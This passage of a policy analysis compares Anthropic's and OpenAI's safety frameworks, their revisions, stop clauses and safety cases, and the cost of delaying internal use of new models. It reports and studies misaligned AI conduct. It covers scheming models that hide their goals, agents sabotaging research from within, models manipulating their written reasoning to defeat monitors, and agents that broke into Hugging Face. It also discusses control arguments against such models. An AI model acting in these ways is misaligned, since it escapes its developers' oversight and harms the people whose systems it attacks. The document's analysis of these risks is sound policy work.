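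The company texts meet some of these conditions. The table covers the four provisions closest to a waiver, although Anthropic's interim measures were meant to be as safe as the safeguards they temporarily replaced.

| Condition | Anthropic 2023, emergency exception | Anthropic 2025, interim measures | OpenAI 2025, leaders accept residual risk | Anthropic 2026, going ahead because others add more risk |
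|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | A public case, as far as possible | A plan | Required for the advisory group's view; no separate rule for overruling it | Required in the risk report |
| Named decider | The board, for any policy change | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or designee | Board and Trust must approve |
| Time limit | None | Until the full safeguards are ready | None | None, but a new report is due every three to six months |
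| Compensating safeguards | None stated | Must give the same level of assurance | None stated | None stated |
| Disclosure | Public, as far as possible | Board and Trust | Public reasoning for major deployments | Public report with redactions |

Anthropic's interim measures came closest to meeting all five, but the company had to tell only the board and the Trust about them. Full publication may be unwise before a weakness is fixed, since it could help attackers find it. Disclosure within the company is less risky. Anthropic now shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and a similar rule for waivers would let the people who understand the system object before the permission expires.

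## Have developers lowered the standard when they could not meet it?

Instead of waiving a rule for one project, a developer can change the rule itself. If the company with the coding agent raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000, the agent's estimate of 1 in 4,000 would meet it, and nobody would have to sign for an exception. The next model with a similar estimate would also pass.

A downward revision makes a framework require less than before. It can be a sensible correction, since the old limit may have been a guess that turned out too strict, or a retreat from a standard that had become inconvenient. Anthropic has left the fullest record for judging which of these a revision is, because it published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026 and kept a log of the changes.

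### The pause in Anthropic's early policies

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and set safeguards for each. The company said this system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training more powerful models if it scaled up its models faster than it could follow the safety procedures. Missing safeguards were enough to trigger the pause, even if the model had shown no harmful behavior.

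The versions in force from October 2024 to February 2026 set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It could use interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it had none, it would withdraw the model from deployment, or delete the model's files if the problem was security. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until it met the security standard. Deleting the files would have ended internal use as well, so this was probably the strongest stop clause in any version.

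The October 2024 rewrite also loosened the requirements for internal use. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), internal use needed only access controls and monitoring, while products open to the public still had to withstand intensive attacks by testers. The looser requirements make sense for misuse, because staff are few and known to the company. They are less reassuring about a misaligned agent, which may be more dangerous inside the company than outside it.

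This rewrite also broadened the exception for reckless competitors by no longer requiring an extreme emergency, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's log describes eleven notable changes from that update, but not this one.

### Two changes shortly before ASL-3 took effect

Anthropic first activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. It had revised the policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

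On 31 March, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The reason is plausible, but the change removed the requirement that Anthropic write the next standard before it had a model it wanted to use.

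Anthropic made the second revision on 14 May, eight days before activation, and it reduced the range of thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote.

The company gave two reasons in its log. First, the danger from weapons-related capabilities came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft by one of the few employees who could steal the model. Second, the danger from automated AI research came mainly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not depend on theft.

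The point about sabotage is sound, since an agent can tamper with training code without leaving the company's network. The point about weapons is weaker, because one employee could publish the stolen files and give many people a model without safeguards.

Anthropic does not appear to have said whether its security would have met the earlier wording. It narrowed the standard the week before using it, which it had little need to do if its security was already adequate under that wording. The timing raises the likelihood that the company changed the rule to fit its defences, but does not establish it.

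### Version 3 drops the pause commitment

Anthropic described its 2024 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It removed this language on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists safeguards for each threshold in two columns. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic does not commit to doing unilaterally.

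Anthropic now includes a safety argument about internal use among its recommendations for the industry. For AI systems with wide access inside a company, it recommends that the developer make "a strong argument" that the systems will not carry out sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

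If the coding-agent company had made the same policy change as Anthropic, it would have begun with a policy requiring an affirmative case that the risk from an agent past the relevant research threshold was acceptable. Under version 3, it could publish its estimate of 1 in 4,000, explain why it thought the benefits justified that risk, and let the 400 engineers keep working.

Anthropic also replaced a demanding security requirement with a recommendation for the industry. RAND, an American research institute, grades the security of AI models on five levels, and the fourth is meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic's old policy would have required something similar for more capable models, though the company had never fully defined it.

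Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. The ASL-3 protections remain, and Anthropic commits to keeping them whatever its competitors do. The revision weakened promises about future models but did not immediately reduce protection for people using Anthropic's products in February 2026. That is less reassuring for internal use, where the most important safeguards are those for models that do not exist yet.

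### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic mainly argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. In the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic also cited the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

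Anthropic also argued that the old rules distorted its judgement. It had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, argued this at length. According to Williams and Freund, he stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and claimed that RAND's highest security level is not currently possible.

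Anthropic's third reason is that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, which it calls a living document. Karnofsky says he expected a new kind of risk policy to change fundamentally. He calls the move away from implied unilateral pauses the biggest change in version 3, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still thought Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and had made such promises harder for other companies and governments to trust. Other critics report that Anthropic employees repeatedly told them the policy was binding, and that people chose jobs partly because of it. Karnofsky has replied that he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

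Anthropic had the right to revise the policy, but that does not show that people were wrong to rely on it. A safety commitment is supposed to hold when the company is later tempted to break it, so one that the company can rewrite at that point offers much less assurance. Readers of the older text could have noticed the exception for competitors, but as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic let many people believe the pause was firm and did not correct them.

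Williams and Freund first reacted fairly negatively to Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment openly, but came to prefer that to the two alternatives they considered. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, but they had already thought that unlikely. It could also have kept the commitment and used the exception, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

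Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have taken an intermediate step, such as requiring its board to approve any deployment above a certain capability or promising a minimum number of staff for its safety goals. Neither commitment would have obliged Anthropic to stop while its competitors continued, so the argument about competition does not explain why version 3 left them out.

### What replaced the commitment

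Version 3 introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, though it will grade itself on them. In his second post on version 3, Mowshowitz called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can alter it at any time.

The risk reports still contain something close to a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from internal use. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately, but as with the earlier sabotage reports, no clause requires Anthropic to withdraw the model if a challenge succeeds.

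Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of the Roadmap's goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks and comparing it with the people it pays to report them. The work is useful, and setting a goal with a deadline probably helped. But it concerns misuse by customers, so it does little to replace an argument about agents inside the company. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the goal.

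### How Anthropic changed the research threshold

Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July 2026. Some of the changes tightened oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction. But it also narrowed the group of employees entitled to a fully unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because Anthropic wanted tighter control over its most sensitive information.

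The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons changed in May. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert team build weapons far more harmful than the COVID-19 pandemic. Under the new wording, a model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists such a team would otherwise need, for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse. Replacing a specialist is a higher bar than helping a team, but the weapon no longer has to be so destructive, so it is unclear which version a model would cross first.

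The threshold for automated AI research matters most here, because the remaining stop clause depends on it. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again on 8 July. A model meets it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal pace and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

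Twice the pace means two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold gain in one year.

The July version added that the overall pace of progress must increase for the threshold to be met. If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a shortage of computer chips halved it, progress would be no faster than before and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argued that there would then be no strong reason to expect runaway acceleration. That fairly describes the threshold's purpose, but it means that AI systems could be doing most of the research, with little human understanding of the result, while the company remained below the threshold.

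Anthropic was close to the threshold at the time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, one week after the new definition took effect, was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in Anthropic's private report implied progress at 1.97 times the normal pace. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

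Even if Anthropic had narrowed the definition to avoid crossing the threshold, it said on 10 November that it had met it. The statement appeared in an amended prospectus (the document a company files before selling shares to the public). Anthropic based it on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had thought the threshold already looked crossed.

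This gives some support to Karnofsky's point about distorted judgement. In February, when crossing a threshold would have required an affirmative case, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the threshold had not been crossed. In November, when the consequences were milder, it declared a threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Another explanation is that Anthropic had a strong reason to disclose this risk whatever its policy said, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it leaves important risks out of its prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

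### When the current clause requires a delay

Anthropic's current stop clause is in an appendix about competitors. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

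A second commitment applies when the competitors are close. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. "Highly capable" means past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Yes, until it has a strong safety argument or loses the lead |
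| Competitors are close, and all of them can make strong safety arguments | Yes, until it matches them |
| Competitors are close, and at least one cannot make such an argument | No |
| It cannot tell how close competitors are, or how good their arguments are | No |
| Its model is below the research threshold, but the argument about sabotage is weak | No |

A delay in the first situation can end without any improvement in safety. If Anthropic led by four months but needed six to build its argument, a competitor would catch up first, and Anthropic could resume with the argument unfinished.

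The third and fourth situations are the most likely for now. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week after Anthropic's November filing, so clear evidence of a lasting lead would be hard to find. OpenAI calls full safety cases for training an aspiration, so Anthropic could hardly have strong evidence that every competitor can make one. It is also unclear whether any single model counts as highly capable, because Anthropic met the threshold through its pace of progress across models. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

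Anthropic can still stop when no clause requires it to. It made this clearer in version 3.1, after readers asked about the wording. The current text says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

Anthropic used that freedom within three weeks of the filing. On 30 November, CEO Dario Amodei explained the six-week delay to pre-training and announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that it was moving well over 100 people to security, alignment and monitoring, and might extend the delay if it was unhappy with its progress by January. Smaller research projects would continue.

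One of the new measures directly restricts internal use. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. Staff can use the model for safety work once the company approves it for internal use. The wait is much longer than the 24-hour block on Mythos Preview. But Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, so here too Anthropic recommends stricter rules for the industry than it has adopted on its own.

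None of this appears to be in the policy yet. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reported in November that Anthropic was considering an update to keep people in control of how it develops its most advanced models. For now, Anthropic's broadest statement about stopping is in Amodei's essay, where he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is a very high bar for stopping, because a company can lack a convincing argument for one model without concluding that AI cannot be built safely.

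### OpenAI's change from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated the risk from each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI could deploy only models rated Medium or lower. It could continue developing models rated High or lower, but could work on a Critical model only to make it safer.

The old rule therefore required the risk to fall before development resumed. Read literally, the 2025 rule lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so it requires less in this respect.

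The newer version is stricter in other respects. It covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, and it requires arguments about misaligned models that the 2023 version did not spell out. The 2023 limit was also less strict than it looked, because OpenAI itself judged how much its safeguards had lowered each risk rating.

The clearest loosening in 2025 was the clause that lets OpenAI lower its requirements after a competitor releases a poorly protected high-risk system. The clause has four conditions: the release is confirmed, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, OpenAI gives public notice, and its safeguards remain stronger than the competitor's. These are tighter than the terms of Anthropic's exception at the time, which could apply when a competitor was only about to pass a threshold. The public notice is also useful, because outsiders would at least know that the standard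 had fallen. Requiring stronger safeguards than the competitor's may offer little protection, since the competitor may have almost none. Protection would then depend mainly on the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that limit. OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has been adding requirements. It had not been running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for RL training of its most capable models, and later added reviews before wider internal use and vetoes over training runs. These changes are substantive because they take computing power and research time.

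They also do not settle what the rewritten framework will require. OpenAI could make monitoring stricter and still weaken the requirement to halt at Critical, the rule that would matter most if a safety case failed. Outsiders will need to compare the two versions clause by clause when the new one is published.

### How to tell a correction from a retreat

Four tests help, though none is decisive by itself.

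Timing is the most obvious sign that a company loosened a rule because it could not meet it. A company has much more to gain from loosening a rule the week before it could apply than years earlier. But companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to use it, so honest corrections will often come shortly before it applies too.

A company should also say which commitments it has dropped, so that staff and outsiders can object. Readers who have to compare two documents may never notice the change. Any replacement commitment should address the same risk, and there should be a consequence if the company fails to meet it. Finally, the people who approve a change should not be the ones who gain from it. Anthropic's changes need only its board's approval, and OpenAI's need only its leaders' approval, so no outsider has to agree.

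| Change | Timing | Dropped duty named? | What replaced it | Who approved it | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: wider exception for competitors | Seven months before ASL-3 took effect | Not among the changes described in the log | A duty to acknowledge the risk and press for regulation | Board | Retreat, and hard to notice |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no need to define the next level's tests early | Seven weeks before ASL-3 | Yes | A promise to reconsider all thresholds at each upgrade | Board | Mixed |
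| Anthropic, May 2025: more insiders excluded | Eight days before ASL-3 | Yes | Nothing | Board | Probably a retreat, though a limited one |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no pause commitment | Two weeks after it said a threshold was getting hard to rule out | Yes, though mainly outside the policy text | Risk reports and goals, with no duty to stop if they fall short | Board | Retreat, openly explained |
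| Anthropic, July 2026: research threshold redefined | One week before METR thinks it may have been crossed | Yes, with reasons | A narrower definition | Board | Probably a correction |
| OpenAI, April 2025: new halt rule and competitor clause | 16 months before it suspected a model was Critical | The competitor clause is explicit | Four conditions, and wider coverage of internal agents | OpenAI's leaders | Mixed |

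The timing of the July 2026 change counts against it, but the change still looks like a correction because Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. A company's actions after a change can be better evidence than its statements at the time.

No developer appears to have announced that it lowered a requirement because it had failed to meet it. The closest case is from February 2026. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had concluded that meeting some of its future commitments unilaterally would be prohibitively costly, and it removed them before it had to meet them.

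## Does requiring a safety case amount to a pause on development?

Requiring a company to make a safety case before using a new model could force it to stop developing AI if it cannot make one, as critics worry. The effect depends on what the rule blocks, how long the case takes to make, and whether competitors have to follow the same rule. The coding-agent company's research would barely slow if it kept the agent from its 400 engineers for three weeks while testers finished the sabotage exercises. But if it had to stop all training until somebody discovered how to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, it would be pausing development for an unknown length of time.

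### What a three-month block would cost

Suppose the company's research goes 1.5 times as fast with its newest model as with no AI help, and 1.3 times as fast with the previous model. The safety case for the newest model takes three months, and staff have to use the previous model until it is done. In that time they do 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 months' worth of unassisted work instead of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Making up the missing 0.6 months' worth takes 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4 months with the newest model, so the block delays the company's research by about 12 days. A rule that stopped all development would delay it by the full three months.

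While a new model is blocked from internal use, staff can still use the older one. The development time lost is the length of the block multiplied by (1 − speed of development with the older model ÷ speed with the new one), so it depends on how much faster staff would work with the new model.

| Research speed with the older model | Research speed with the newest model | Progress lost in three months |
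|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times normal | 1.5 times normal | 0.4 months |
| 1.5 times normal | 3 times normal | 1.5 months |
| 3 times normal | 10 times normal | 2.1 months |
| All development stops | All development stops | 3 months |

This calculation leaves out the most important use of a new model, which is building the next one. If a successor needs nine months of unassisted work, the company can build it in six months at 1.5 times normal speed, or in 6.4 months with the block. The successor needs its own safety case, so the delays add up across generations.

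At ten times normal speed, the same work would take 27 days, and the company could build three generations in the time it takes to write one safety case. If internal use were blocked, the company would have to work at three times normal speed and would finish only one generation in that time. The block would then largely set the pace of development, even though the company could train as much as it liked. Real training runs also need time and computing power, so the difference would probably be smaller. But people who fear that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can check would see this slowdown as the main benefit of the rule.

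The speeds in the first row seem plausible, given the developers' own figures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. This measures effort, although Kahn describes it as more than three days of research output a day, and agents may spend much of that effort on work that nobody would have given to a person. OpenAI gets 1.31 times as much done if an agent's workday adds a tenth as much as a person's, and 2.55 times as much if it adds half as much.

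People also still do much of the work. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning. The median researcher spent more than $600 a day running agents, while those at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000, so a block would affect some researchers much more than others.

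METR's calculation that Anthropic is progressing at 1.97 times the normal pace gives a rough upper limit on how much progress the company would lose by withholding a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* attributed the near doubling to help from AI. If that is right, and Anthropic took every model away from its researchers for three months, it would lose about a month and a half of progress at its current pace. It would lose less by taking away only the newest model. Neither company appears to have published how much its newest model adds to the one before it, which is needed to calculate that smaller loss.

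Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small block of this kind. At the speeds in the first row, it would set the company back by just under two days of progress, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law would set it back by 8 to 12. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models followed once self-improvement took off, which he thinks is optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days. Amodei answers that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

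A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has learned that the model is safe, while a safety case could take less than 14 days or never be finished.

### Which activity the rule blocks

A rule that covered only releases would do little to slow development. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Elon Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did so would lose revenue but keep improving its models.

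A rule that covered training would be much closer to a pause. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they want the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

It may soon be difficult to show that monitoring still works. Kahn reported that OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned that developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning. Advanced models can manipulate that reasoning, and they can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects that confidence in monitoring will increasingly limit progress. If nobody could show that monitoring still worked, the proposal would stop development at the first threshold.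 But according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the essay does not specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training falls between the two. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that the company's smaller research projects would make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. A company that stops one stage of its work can usually do something useful in another, so a six-week stop sets it back by less than six weeks.

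### Greenblatt's case that the argument would take years

Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher who thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning, made the most detailed argument that a strict requirement would mean a very long pause. In early 2025, he considered AI systems that could outperform top human experts at virtually any task a person can do remotely. He estimated that if companies built such systems within four years, they would have less than a 20% chance of making "high-assurance" safety cases.

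He used "high assurance" to mean a thorough, auditable argument that a company is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He suggested limiting that risk to 0.25% over the company's lifetime. He guessed that going ahead would be roughly acceptable at that level if the company were under no pressure to hurry, and he had some sympathy for a limit of 1%. He weighed the risk against the deaths that would occur during a delay, about 0.7% of the world's population each year.

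The safety case would have to cover theft of the model, misaligned goals, and people inside the company using the AI's labour to seize power. Greenblatt thought that protecting against theft would very likely require the highest of RAND's five security levels, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. He expected no company to reach that level within four years, especially without severely reducing its productivity.

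The main difficulty with misaligned goals is scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. Greenblatt initially thought scheming reasonably likely and doubted that any existing test could rule it out. He saw perhaps a 15% chance that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models would all give reassuring results. If they did, he could imagine lowering his estimate of the probability of scheming to about 3%.

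Getting from 3% to 0.25% requires much more evidence. Among 10,000 models that looked equally reassuring, 300 would be schemers. For all but about 24 of them, the developer would need to either detect the scheming or show that the model could do no catastrophic harm. Greenblatt writes that this requires a likelihood ratio of 13:1, meaning evidence 13 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is not. The exact figure is closer to 12:1, but this doesn't affect his argument. Even if the developer succeeded, the remaining risk of scheming from this one model would use up the whole 0.25%, leaving no room for the risk of theft or for risks from the company's other models.

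The developer could try to supply the missing factor with a control argument, which aims to show that monitoring and restrictions would stop even a scheming model. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a tenfold reduction in risk would be infeasible without measures so burdensome that the company fell behind more reckless ones. For a fourfold reduction, he put that chance at about 25%. If his estimates are independent, the chance of getting both the reassuring evidence and a feasible tenfold reduction is 15% × 60%, or 9%, before accounting for security. He does not combine them this way, and a developer might find another route, but his figure of under 20% looks reasonable if one accepts his premises.

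He considered two ways out. Researchers might learn to read a model's internal workings almost completely, which he thought very unlikely in the time available. Or earlier AI systems might do much of the safety research. On optimistic assumptions, a company might have one year with AI that triples the speed of research labour and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. After losing half the benefit to delays and difficulties, it would gain about six years' worth of work. But about five of those years would come from the faster AI, which might sabotage the research, so the company would need a safety case for that system before using it.

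Greenblatt concluded that a company that waited for such a case would have to wait many years and would lose its position at the frontier. He therefore expected companies to delay only briefly. At the time, few had publicly accepted that slowing down for safety might be a good idea, and none had asked its employees to hold it to a clear promise to stop. He doubted that companies would pause even if they thought they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, though some might if their leaders thought the risk was above 50%.

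He also argued that a company notably more careful than its competitors usually should not pause, because a pause would prevent it from using its powerful but unproven AI to reduce the danger from everyone else's AI, for example through safety research.

### How far the argument reaches

Greenblatt's estimates are personal judgments, and he acknowledges that estimates of scheming depend heavily on a person's prior beliefs. Someone who started with a 1% chance of scheming instead of 3% would need about a fourfold reduction. He also applied a very demanding standard to very capable AI. The coding agent's safety case concerns sabotage and escape, and most such acts by a weaker agent would not threaten humanity's survival. A developer could fail to meet his standard for a future system and still write an adequate case for the agent.

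Narrowing how a model is used also weakens Greenblatt's conclusion. A company could keep a very capable model on an isolated network, have it check mathematical proofs, and defend a much smaller claim. Greenblatt's partial answer is that a safety case gets harder to make as a system becomes more useful for safety and security work. If he is right, a careful company would struggle to justify the uses that could make its next model safer, though it could easily justify uses that hardly matter. The company still wouldn't have to stop completely, and some of the narrow uses would be valuable.

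His argument about responsible companies has a more serious weakness, because every company can believe it is the responsible one. He expects this, since leaders tend to be optimistic about how well they would run things and less careful ones will reason the same way. If all of them follow the advice, nobody pauses, including those whose continued work makes the world more dangerous. The advice only helps if a company can judge its own carefulness better than its competitors judge theirs.

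Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, described how, even with weaker models, a company may spend a long time unable to show either that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons-related capabilities was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A strict safety-case rule would stop a company throughout such a period. Karnofsky thinks a company that stopped alone would look alarmist because it would have no strong evidence of danger to show outsiders.

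Supporters of the rule would reply that it puts the burden of proof on the developer to stop companies in these conditions. A developer can also end this kind of pause by producing an adequate safety case, so it has a strong reason to start work on one early and to fund the research.

That incentive works only if the goal looks reachable. Karnofsky reports that Anthropic's staff worked urgently on resisting jailbreaks, which turned out to be ambitious but achievable. The next set of safeguards seemed so daunting that staff lost that urgency, and their options appeared to be long shots or ordinary gradual improvement. A safety-case requirement could therefore produce a lot of useful work if the case takes months to make, but surprisingly little if it takes many years.

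### Stopping while competitors continue

The competition argument is strongest for long stops. The three-month block in the first row of the table would set a company back 12 days, so one with a lead of several months would easily stay ahead. A three-year stop would put it far behind. Anthropic used the same argument to justify dropping its pause commitment, so it matters whether a company could survive the delay it faces.

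Some evidence suggests that shorter delays weaken a developer's competitive position. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quoted Amodei as saying in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. Anthropic's staff used the model during much of that time, so any loss would have come mainly from withholding the release. The post also cited a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors. A company may stress such losses to look principled to the public or to protect itself from investors' lawsuits, but it would be strange if delays caused none.

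Another argument for continuing development comes from OpenAI's Pachocki, whom Kahn quotes as saying that the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is "the need to build defensive systems". Kahn finds this circular because it answers the danger from powerful AI with more powerful AI. The argument need not be circular if defenders can safely use a model before attackers have one as good. But defence requires the company to use the model for particular jobs, such as finding flaws in software. That might justify a narrow safety case or a short waiver, but it is a weaker reason to let the same model design its successor.

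If the leading developer stops, the companies behind it might slow down too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to draw on. This is plausible where followers copy or steal from the leader, but it would not stop a well-funded competitor from doing its own research. The effect could also be weaker when a developer is blocked from using a model internally, since outsiders learn less from a model they never see.

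A rule that bound every major developer would remove most of the disadvantage. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a scheme in which frontier developers pause together when one of them discovers a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development on detecting such capabilities. This is strong support for pausing when someone finds danger, but the survey does not show how many experts would want a company to stop because it had failed to prove that a model was safe, which would happen much more often.

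Greenblatt argued against a company stopping alone. He set aside a pause binding everyone, which he accepts would be different. He thought strong coordination between companies could be very useful but that they had shown little interest in it. That interest has since grown. Altman and Brockman now want shared standards, and Diario TI reported their complaint that a company slowing down alone cannot know whether others are slowing down too.

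Governments have been less keen. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that US President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international rules, though less so about domestic ones. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world.

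### Pacing as an alternative to pausing

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support, and Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". AI Futures Project describes pacing as controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed, either within a country or, as the signatories wanted, internationally.

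The letter's supporters distinguish pacing from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes AI safety writer Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine. Mowshowitz adds that most of the signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents do, but want to avoid the much faster progress that automated research could bring. Requiring a safety case before a model can work on its successor would serve that aim fairly directly, and researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime.

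Amodei made the argument at greater length two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown a level of misalignment that he thought could be catastrophic in a more capable swarm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

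In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong, so he thinks developers could now make good use of a slowdown. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

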